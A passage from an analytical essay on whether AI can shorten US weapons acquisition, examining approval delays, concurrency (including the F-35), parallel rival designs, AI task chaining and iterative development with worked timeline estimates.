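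In January 2026 the Pentagon's AI strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements in testing, contracting and hiring unless they are set by law. That could save a lot of effort. In the 2015 study, the managers of an F-22 fighter upgrade asked to skip 17 requirements and got permission for two, and other officials said it was often easier to do the paperwork than to seek a waiver. But the board cannot waive the budget process or the laws on operational testing, and it cannot supply missing staff. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) gives the example of a new engineer, who must wait most of a year for a security clearance before starting meaningful work.

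Congress put some of the changes into law in the 2026 defence act. According to GAO, the act requires the Secretary of Defense to make sure the system delivers weapons quickly, and it supports managing weapons in portfolios and buying more commercial products. The act also authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance committee for military AI. By August 2026 the Pentagon had set up none of the three, although their deadlines had passed.

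There is little evidence so far that any of this has shortened fielding times. The Pentagon missed its own July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. In a survey from mid-2026, no Pentagon decision-maker reported getting software authorised for a military network in under six months, and Kane and Chaudhry say a single authorisation can take 12 to 18 months. GAO warned in the title of a 3 December 2026 report that the services' reforms of requirements and portfolio management "risk missing goals".

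The rise in average delivery time to over 12 years is weak evidence against the reforms, because most of the programmes in that average started long before them. The time to agree a requirement or sign a contract would show an effect sooner, but the Joint Staff's records of the old process are unreliable, so it will be hard to find a sound baseline for comparison. Opening an approved document in the Joint Staff's computer system could change the recorded approval date, and in one case the system showed a review more than nine times as long as the sponsor's own records did.

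The reforms could also slow some decisions. Steckler points out that a portfolio executive's office takes on contracting, airworthiness and cybersecurity work that several teams used to share. The Pentagon lost about 8 per cent of its civilian staff in 2025, including specialists. Central control has not always brought speed, either. A single office has run the F-35 fighter programme for three services since 2001, yet the programme has had more than a decade of delays.

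### Ukraine, LUCAS and Replicator

Three recent cases show what can happen when governments remove some of the usual steps:

| Case | What the government removed or avoided | What still took time | AI's part in the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's unmanned systems | Most of the testing and approval time | Making drones, training pilots | None reported |
| LUCAS | Most of the original design work, and a long contracting process | Building and delivering the drones | None reported |
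| Replicator | A separate budget request | Choosing systems, contracting, production | None reported |

Before 2022 Ukraine took one to two years on average to test and approve an unmanned system, and it now takes as little as two weeks. The typical speed-up is probably smaller than the 26 to 52 times calculated from these figures, because they compare an old average with the best new cases. Steckler attributes the change to the threat to the country's survival and the supply of cheap alternatives. Approval is also only part of the wait, since Ukrainian soldiers say that pilots need about three months of training before they are minimally effective.

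LUCAS, the attack drone that flew in combat less than a year after its contract, was funded through a Pentagon scheme for fielding innovative technology quickly. The scheme dates from 2022, before the November 2025 strategy, so LUCAS is better evidence for the scheme than for the recent reforms. LUCAS also copied a proven design, and the Pentagon might have needed far longer to approve a drone that did not.

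Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, funded Replicator with money the services already had, so that it would not have to wait for its own budget line. But the programme ran into other delays. The services still controlled the contracts and made the Replicator team use their existing contracting arrangements, so removing the budget step did not help much. A committee of officers from the different services chose the drones, and some of the officers may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. One office managed the Switchblade's aircraft and another managed its munition.

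Comparing LUCAS with Replicator is useful because the same military bought both within a few years. The comparison is limited, though, because LUCAS was one drone from one small company, while Replicator was supposed to deliver thousands of systems of several kinds. A shortage of parts and factories would have slowed the larger order even with perfect contracts.

Requirements documents allow a closer comparison. McGrath and colleagues studied Special Operations Command, which buys equipment for American special forces. The command took an average of 157 days to approve each of five full-length documents, and 85 days for each of 15 in a shorter format. The Navy averaged 336 days for full-length documents. The samples are small, and special forces may ask for simpler equipment, but the differences are large. They predate today's AI agents, so they must come from how people organised the work.

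### What a total war would change

Steckler expects total war to lower most barriers, but not all. Political obstacles would probably fall first, followed by bureaucratic ones. Within weeks of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the United States created a War Production Board with sweeping powers over industry. Shortages of parts, rare minerals and older types of chip would last much longer, and commanders would still refuse equipment that put their own troops at unacceptable risk.

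Ukraine fits this prediction well. Approval became much faster, but after years of effort the country still needs Chinese parts. Even there, senior leaders at first resisted small piloted drones because they looked too low-tech, and accepted them only under pressure from the front. But Ukraine is a weak test of the theory because the theory is partly based on its experience.

The Pentagon signed the LUCAS contract before its 2026 war with Iran, which suggests that total war is not always necessary for fast approval and funding. The bureaucratic problems that held Replicator back suggest that a public deadline and a powerful sponsor are not always enough. Steckler thinks a total war would have cleared those problems away. That seems plausible, but the United States has not fought such a war since 1945.

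Smaller wars have a mixed record. American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan urgently requested vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs. Delays of several years led to hundreds of deaths, but the wars did not threaten America's survival or force its leaders to put everything else aside. Even after the United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16s to Ukraine, the first jets did not arrive until August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently.

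### A limit or a policy

People who see approval as a limit that AI cannot change can point to Congress. *Improving Defense Resourcing* (Bartels, 2022) describes Pentagon budgeting as "a technical approach to a political issue". AI could estimate the cost of a missile and a submarine, but politicians would still disagree about which to buy. The Air Force has tried for over a decade to retire the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, and use the money for a better one. Committees in both houses of Congress have repeatedly blocked this because they are not satisfied with the plans to replace it. A better-written budget request would probably not have resolved the dispute.

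Others treat approval as a policy that can change overnight under pressure, because if people created most of the steps, they can also remove them. They can point to Ukraine, Special Operations Command and the Pentagon's past. The Pentagon's first general policy for buying weapons, issued in 1971, was seven pages long and called for few layers of authority. The F-16 and the F-117 stealth aircraft went through a simpler process than later programmes.

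The two views are compatible if the approval stage contains both kinds of delay. Automation can't resolve a disagreement over priorities, but a government can let one person settle it or decide that speed matters more. AI might help create the pressure to do so, since Congress could change its mind quickly if an enemy fielded AI-designed missiles.

But a government that could act quickly won't necessarily do so. A 2011 US Army study reviewed half a century of attempts to reform weapons buying and called success "an elusive goal". AEI's *Durable Defense* (2026) likewise says that the Pentagon has resisted lasting change despite repeated reforms. In 2013 the Pentagon planned to try a much simpler process on one programme from each service, then put the trial on hold because officials could not find programmes that met its conditions. Reformers also tend to face a build-up of rules. Officials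 add a rule after a weapon fails or goes over budget to prevent a repeat, and each rule is easier to defend than the whole collection.

A forecaster should therefore use at least two values for approval time, one for ordinary politics and one for a crisis, and say how likely the crisis is. It would be a mistake to use the peacetime value for every scenario, or to assume that a government will act as if it were at war before a war has started.

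### Reasons to keep some reviews

Some of the time spent on review improves the weapon. Sponsors in the 2021 study said that comments from other offices had improved their requirements documents, and did not see answering them as a hindrance. In the 2015 survey, officials rated 24 of the 49 kinds of information as highly valuable, including the plans for technology, cost and testing. But programme managers thought reviews added high value to only 10 per cent of the documents. This suggests keeping the most useful documents and cutting the number of offices that check them, though managers may undervalue reviews that make work for them.

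Reviews can also protect soldiers. The US military rushed the M-16 rifle into service in Vietnam, where it often failed, and in the early 2000s the Army issued untested body armour. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing three aircrew. The batteries were working largely automatically, and a later inquiry found that their operators had no way to question the sensor readings. The Patriot had been through decades of testing, so more review does not guarantee safety. But Kane and Chaudhry argue that the risk is greater with AI models that the Pentagon wants to field within weeks. The cuts to the Pentagon's test office make such problems harder to catch.

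Another reason is money. Lawfare's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (2025) criticised proposals in that year's defence bill to reduce the cost data that companies must give the Pentagon. With less data, officials might sign a contract sooner but be less able to tell whether the price was fair.

Steckler would keep minimum standards for how mature a technology must be and how well systems work together, and apply much lighter checks to cheap weapons with narrow uses, which units can abandon if they fail.

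### Cutting approval from 24 months to six

Suppose a crisis persuades the government to approve and fund the example missile in six months. The other stages stay the same, except that the last column assumes instant design:

| Approval and funding | Months for that stage | Whole programme (months) | Whole programme with instant design (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present process | 24 | 144 | 108 |
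| Instant writing, if writing took half the stage | 12 | 132 | 96 |
| Crisis | 6 | 126 | 90 |

Urgency alone saves 18 months without any AI, half as much as instant design saves. With both urgency and instant design, the programme takes seven and a half years, a speed-up of 1.6. Removing the last six months of approval as well would raise the speed-up only to 1.71, because the missile would still need 84 months of prototype building, testing, production and training.

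Rushing approval could also lose time. If the army asks for too short a range and discovers the mistake at the end of testing, engineers have to repeat design, prototype building and testing, which takes 84 months at present speeds. On average, the 18 months saved would be lost if the rush made such a mistake 21 percentage points more likely. With instant design, repeating the work takes 48 months, so the rush would have to make the mistake about 38 percentage points more likely to cancel the saving. Faster design therefore makes it safer to hurry the approval of a missile, as long as the army can afford a second set of prototypes.

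## Overlapping, merging or removing stages

The estimates so far have mostly kept the example programme's six stages in a fixed order. A critic of the bottleneck argument can reply that people chose those stages and could change them, perhaps with AI's help. They could overlap or merge stages, build rival designs in parallel, or choose a weapon that needs fewer stages.

If all six stages ran at once, the programme would take only as long as its longest stage, design, which takes 36 months. That would be a fourfold speed-up without any AI. Instant design would then save only six more months, because testing and production take 30 months each. No real programme could overlap all its stages completely, since a missile has to be built before it can be tested, but partial overlap is common.

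### Starting production before testing ends

Concurrency means starting a later stage, usually production, before an earlier one, usually testing, has finished. Suppose the army starts producing the example missile 15 months before the tests end. If the tests find nothing serious, units get the missile after 129 months instead of 144. If they do find a serious fault, the factory has to stop, change its tools and rebuild the missiles it has already made. On average:

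expected saving = months of overlap − (probability of a fault × delay it causes)

Delay here means the extra time lost because production had already started. If overlap saves 15 months, but a fault with a probability of 0.4 would add a 20-month delay, the expected delay is 8 months and the expected net saving is 7. At a fault probability of 0.75, overlap no longer saves time on average, because the expected delay is also 15 months.

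AI might make faults rarer by improving designs, and repairs quicker by redesigning faulty parts and replanning the factory's work:

| | Probability of a fault | Delay (months) | Expected saving (months) | Total if a fault appears (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.4 | 20 | 7 | 149 |
| AI halves the probability | 0.2 | 20 | 11 | 149 |
| AI halves the delay | 0.4 | 10 | 11 | 139 |
| AI halves both | 0.2 | 10 | 13 | 139 |

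If AI halves the delay from a fault, to ten months, even a programme that has a fault finishes five months sooner than it would have without overlap. The average doesn't show this benefit. AI could therefore make concurrency a fairly safe way to save time, though not necessarily money. But halving the delay may be optimistic because rebuilding finished missiles is physical work, and an unfamiliar AI design could make faults more likely.

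### The record of concurrency

Glass (1988), in *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, compared 14 weapons that the Pentagon developed in the 1970s. He measured concurrency as the share of initial operational testing that each programme planned to finish after production had been authorised:

| Concurrency | Programmes | Average unit cost, as a share of the plan | Average delay, as a share of planned length |
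|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 288% | 49% |
| Medium | 5 | 233% | 71% |
| Low | 5 | 193% | 59% |

Concurrency explained only a couple of per cent of the variation in delays and about 14 per cent of the variation in cost growth. The cost result, though stronger, depends heavily on one weapon, the Copperhead artillery shell, which cost over five times as much as planned. Without it, the average for the high-concurrency group falls to 208 per cent, below that of the medium-concurrency group.

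Glass measured each delay against the programme's own plan. If concurrent programmes had more ambitious plans and slipped by a similar proportion, they may still have delivered sooner than they would have without overlap. The data don't show whether they did, because nobody knows how long the same weapons would have taken with their stages run in sequence.

Starting production before testing was complete had mixed results. The Pentagon approved production of the Pershing I missile more than two years before field testing began, and the missile met its main goals without significant delays or cost increases. The Army began producing an anti-aircraft gun called DIVAD well before its tests were complete. The tests raised doubts about whether it worked, especially at long range, and the Pentagon cancelled it after buying 146.

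Official attitudes to concurrency have changed with perceived urgency. The Pentagon adopted a policy of "fly before buy" in 1969, but its science advisers recommended more concurrency in 1977 because development was taking too long. GAO's *Weapon Systems* (1990) argued that the improved security environment allowed the Pentagon to wait until it knew whether weapons worked. A government that feared an enemy's AI-designed missiles might reasonably decide not to wait.

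### The F-35

The F-35 fighter is the best-known example of the risks of concurrency. The Pentagon began the programme in 2001 with a lot of overlap between development, testing and production, and expected full-rate production in 2012. By 2012 it had moved that date to 2019, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2013). Engineers had completed only about a third of the development flight tests, but the Pentagon planned to buy 289 aircraft for $57.8 billion before those tests ended.

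Aircraft that Lockheed Martin had already built then needed changes. Defense Update's *F-35 Costs Expected to Top Half a Trillion Through 2037* gives GAO's estimate that retrofits would cost over $1.7 billion, including about $900 million for the first four production batches. The total is less than half a per cent of the programme's estimated cost of $396 billion. If retrofits had been the only drawback, fielding the aircraft a few years sooner might have been worth it.

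The wider losses were much greater. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) reports that the original development programme ended in March 2024, over a decade late, and that acquisition costs were $250 billion above the first estimate. GAO identifies concurrency and inadequate knowledge as major causes, but doesn't say how much each contributed. POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste, warned in *21 Billion Worth of F-35 Concurrency Orphans* that the services could be stuck with less capable early aircraft.

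However, the Marine Corps declared its first F-35 squadron ready for combat in 2015, almost nine years before development formally ended. A strict rule against overlap would have delayed those aircraft, unless it had also made development much faster.

The same problem returned with an upgrade to the jet's computers and software. Newly built F-35s went straight into storage while testers worked on the upgrade, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2024. The Pentagon refused new jets for a year, until July 2024, and then accepted them with cut-down software, according to Defense One (2025). All 110 aircraft that Lockheed delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days. In June 2026, Aviation Week's *Six F-35Bs Delivered To Marines So Far Without New Radars* reported another case, in which a new radar was late.

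Production of the stored jets had got ahead of development, so a faster factory would only have put more jets in storage. AI that wrote and checked software faster might have helped, although GAO also blames hardware problems.

AI could also remove one reason for concurrency. GAO reports that the Navy ordered six frigates for over $3.4 billion before finishing their basic and functional design, and that it stopped work on four of them in November 2025. If design took weeks instead of years, a shipyard would lose little time by waiting for it.

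Some overlap is less risky because the parts are fairly independent. In *Exploring Parallel Development in the Context of Agile Acquisition*, Drezner and Simpson (2017) examine an approach that deliberately develops a weapon's main elements separately. For example, one team could build the basic software while others write the programs that run on it. This works only if the teams agree early on how the elements will connect, and someone still has to test them together.

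### Building rival designs side by side

A programme can also pursue several designs at once, so that one failure doesn't send everyone back to the start. Suppose each design for a new missile has a 50 per cent chance of working, and the army needs 48 months to build and test prototypes of it. If the army tries one design at a time until one works, it loses an average of 48 months to failures. If it tries three at once and their outcomes are independent, at least one works 87.5 per cent of the time, and the average loss falls to about seven months.

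To go faster, the army would pay for an average of 3.4 sets of prototypes and tests instead of two. AI could make the extra designs almost free, but the army would still have to pay for the extra missiles. All three designs might also fail together if the same AI made the same mistake in each.

Crash programmes have used both rival designs and overlapping stages:

| Programme | What ran in parallel | Time taken | What it paid for speed |
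|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Three ways of enriching uranium, reactors to make plutonium, and two kinds of bomb | About three years from Army control to the first test in 1945 | About $2 billion at the time, partly for plants that soon closed |
| Polaris | A new missile, its submarine and its navigation system | About four years to the first patrol in 1960 | A first version with a shorter range than planned |
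| Operation Warp Speed | Six vaccine candidates, with manufacturing under way during trials | About seven months to the first US authorisation in December 2020 | Over $10 billion, partly for candidates the United States never authorised |

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, benefited from studying more than one bomb design. In 1944 its scientists found that plutonium from reactors would not work in the simple gun-type bomb they had planned. They were already studying another design, implosion, and moved most of their effort to it. With only one plutonium design, they would have had to start again.

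For Polaris, the Navy took a submarine that was already under construction, cut it in two and inserted a section for the missiles. It also accepted a first missile with a range of about 1,200 nautical miles instead of 1,500, and fielded a longer-range version later. Glass lists Polaris among the programmes that defence advisers considered successful examples of concurrency.

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines, comes closest to a test of instant design. Moderna settled on its vaccine's genetic sequence two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Vaccines had usually taken many years, so rearranging the work saved a lot of time. But even with emergency funding, the work after the design still took about 11 months, because thousands of volunteers had to receive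 the vaccine or a placebo and researchers had to wait for enough of them to fall ill.

None of the three owed its speed mainly to AI. They had money, political support and a willingness to pay for work that might prove useless. A government with the same priorities could use AI to find more work to do in parallel, but it would still have to accept that some of that work might be wasted.

### Merging steps into blocks

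Each time work passes from one person to another, someone has to explain it, check it or wait for a reply. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer and colleagues model how AI could remove some of these handovers. A job consists of steps in a fixed order. A person can do a step alone, or let AI do it and check the result. AI can also do several neighbouring steps as a block, which they call a chain, and a person then checks only the end result. If the AI fails, it tries the whole chain again. The expected time is:

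time for one final check / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Each q is the AI's chance of succeeding at one step. A longer chain needs fewer checks, but is more likely to fail.

In one of their examples, a person needs 25 hours for the first step, 6 for the second and 8 for the third. AI succeeds at these steps 95, 30 and 90 per cent of the time, and the final check takes 4 hours. If a manager considers each step separately, people do the first two, AI does the third, and the job takes 35.4 hours. If AI does all three as a chain, the job takes 15.6 hours on average, including failed attempts, so it makes sense to give AI the second step as well, even though it fails at that step 70 per cent of the time.

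This also means that gains from better AI can come late and in jumps. Another example has only the 6-hour and 8-hour steps, and the AI finds the 6-hour one much harder. The hours below follow from the paper's formula:

| AI success at the easier step | AI success at the harder step | Fastest arrangement | Expected hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Under 0.1% | People do both | 14.0 |
| 90% | 31% | AI does only the easier step | 10.4 |
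| 95% | 57% | AI does both, with one check | 7.4 |
| 100% | 100% | AI does both, with one check | 4.0 |

Raising success at the easier step from 50 to 90 per cent saves 3.6 hours, while raising it from 90 to 100 per cent saves another 6.4. The switch to a chain comes at about 92 per cent. An analyst who measured AI's effect just before that point would underestimate what slightly better AI could do. This is a good reason not to project the modest gains of early 2026 far into the future.

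For a weapon, the delay from repeated attempts depends largely on how long the final check takes. The three-step chain needs almost four attempts on average. Four reviews of a design document would be tolerable, but four three-month rounds of flight tests would take a year. Physical work also breaks up the chains. AI might take a missile from requirements to production drawings without a handover, but then a workshop has to build it and a crew has to fire it before AI can analyse the results.

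Demirer and colleagues looked for chains in 872 occupations, whose tasks a language model had put in order, and in 525 business processes, whose order practitioners had documented. Steps done with AI were next to each other more often than chance would produce, but the average chain was only 1.45 steps long in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. In the occupations, AI was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to do a step if it also did a neighbouring one, after adjusting for the type of work. AI use two steps away made no clear difference.

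They also predicted that firms would use less AI where the steps suited to it were scattered. The business processes fitted this prediction, but the occupations showed no clear effect. These results are all associations, so they don't prove that chaining caused the pattern. Because the chains were so short, the results also provide little direct evidence of the predicted jumps. However, the data on AI use come from a 2025 study of conversations with Claude, and agents have since completed much longer pieces of work, including the proof projects that took days instead of years.

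A government can also merge steps without AI. A single contract for several phases would avoid some of the waits for new contracts that Jardine and colleagues found, but would make it harder to replace a company if its design was bad. The Pentagon tried a similar approach in the 1960s, called Total Package Procurement, and abandoned it after problems with the C-5 transport aircraft and other programmes.

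### Fielding a simpler version first

GAO recommends changing what a programme tries to deliver. It contrasts the Pentagon's usual linear development with the iterative development it found at leading companies:

| | Linear development | Iterative development |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Fixed in full at the start | Change as the team learns what works |
| Aim | Meet the original requirements | Meet users' needs |
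| Measure of progress | Original cost, schedule and performance targets | Repeated checks on whether the product still deserves investment |

In iterative development, the cycles of design, testing and production often overlap. The team first aims for a minimum viable product, the simplest version that users would find valuable, and adds other features later. The companies GAO studied review the case for a product at least every six months and hold back most of the money until they have a design that works.

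Suppose the army accepts a first version of the missile that uses an existing motor and sensor, and this halves the time for design, prototype building and testing. Units would then get it after 102 months, compared with 108 months for the original missile if design were instant. Reducing the requirements would save slightly more time than the best possible design AI. With both changes, the first version would arrive after 84 months, a speed-up of 1.71. The army would have to wait longer for the full capability, and the simpler missile might not stop the drones it was meant for.

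Few American programmes work this way. GAO found that only 16 of 48 had produced, started or planned a minimum viable product that fully met its definition, and another ten planned one that partly met it. Of 23 programmes on the Pentagon's rapid route, 14 did not intend to develop a minimum viable product. Almost every programme said it used or planned to use user feedback, but only 13 of the 48 had or planned formal agreements to keep users involved during development.

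GAO's evidence for iterative development comes from 14 leading companies that it chose partly for their innovation and financial success, so the sample would miss companies that used the same methods and failed. Updating a product after it is sold is also much harder for a missile sealed in its launch tube than for a phone. Iteration seems most promising for weapons with replaceable software and parts.

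### Uncrewed combat aircraft

Recent uncrewed combat aircraft show how choosing a simpler product can remove work. In April 2024 the US Air Force selected Anduril and General Atomics to develop jets that would fly alongside piloted fighters. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October. Fighter programmes have often taken much longer to reach a first flight.

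Both companies had a head start. General Atomics had already flown a related aircraft, the XQ-67A, and Anduril had bought the firm that began designing Anduril's aircraft. Anduril also chose a business-jet engine and tried to use materials and parts that many ordinary suppliers could make. Neither aircraft carries a pilot, so neither needs a cockpit, an oxygen system or an ejection seat. The T-7A's designers spent years on its escape system, so leaving one out could save a lot of testing.

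These choices explain much of the speed without the use of AI in design. No public figures seem to separate the time saved by AI tools from the time saved by earlier designs, commercial parts and competition. AI's direct share looks small on the available evidence.

AI's indirect share could be larger, because software that flies the aircraft makes it possible to leave out the pilot, and that change to the product shortens development. Gustafson argued that people use faster tools to attempt bigger jobs, but here a capable tool allows a smaller one. Engineers do have to test whether the software behaves safely in situations that a pilot would otherwise handle, which offsets some of the saving.

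First flight is also an early milestone. Boeing's T-7A reached it quickly too, then needed years of testing. The uncrewed jets may need less testing because they are simpler, but a fair comparison would measure the time until ordinary units can use them.

### The steps that remain

Suppose AI makes design of the original missile instant and the army overlaps production with prototyping and testing as much as possible. The factory prepares while prototypes are being built and tested, and finishes its first deliveries on the day testing ends. If no serious fault appears, the programme still takes 78 months: 24 for approval, 48 for prototypes and testing, and 6 for training. That is a speed-up of 1.85, compared with 1.33 for instant design alone. Production takes 30 months, as before, but it is no longer on the critical path, so a faster factory would not bring the first missile any sooner.

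Prototype building and testing are harder to overlap. Engineers can test a motor while others build the body, but only a complete missile can show how all the parts behave together in flight. Running more tests at once helps only when no test depends on the results of another. If engineers have to understand one failure before choosing the next test, extra missiles and test ranges will not remove the wait. Better simulation could reduce the number of test rounds, but engineers would still have to carry out the rest.

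Some physical processes, such as the hardening of solid propellant, also take a minimum time. Changing the propellant's formula might shorten that time but would require new tests. A design without solid propellant would remove the step, though the replacement would have its own requirements.

Approval could overlap with cheap design work, since officials can debate whether to buy a missile while AI designs it. But someone has to agree to pay for expensive work, such as building prototypes or a factory, before a company starts it. AI does not remove the need for that decision, though the government can make it earlier and with less information, as it did for Operation Warp Speed.

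Training could start on simulators before the first missiles arrive, which might take several of its six months off the critical path. Soldiers would still need some time with the real equipment, partly to find out where the simulator was wrong.
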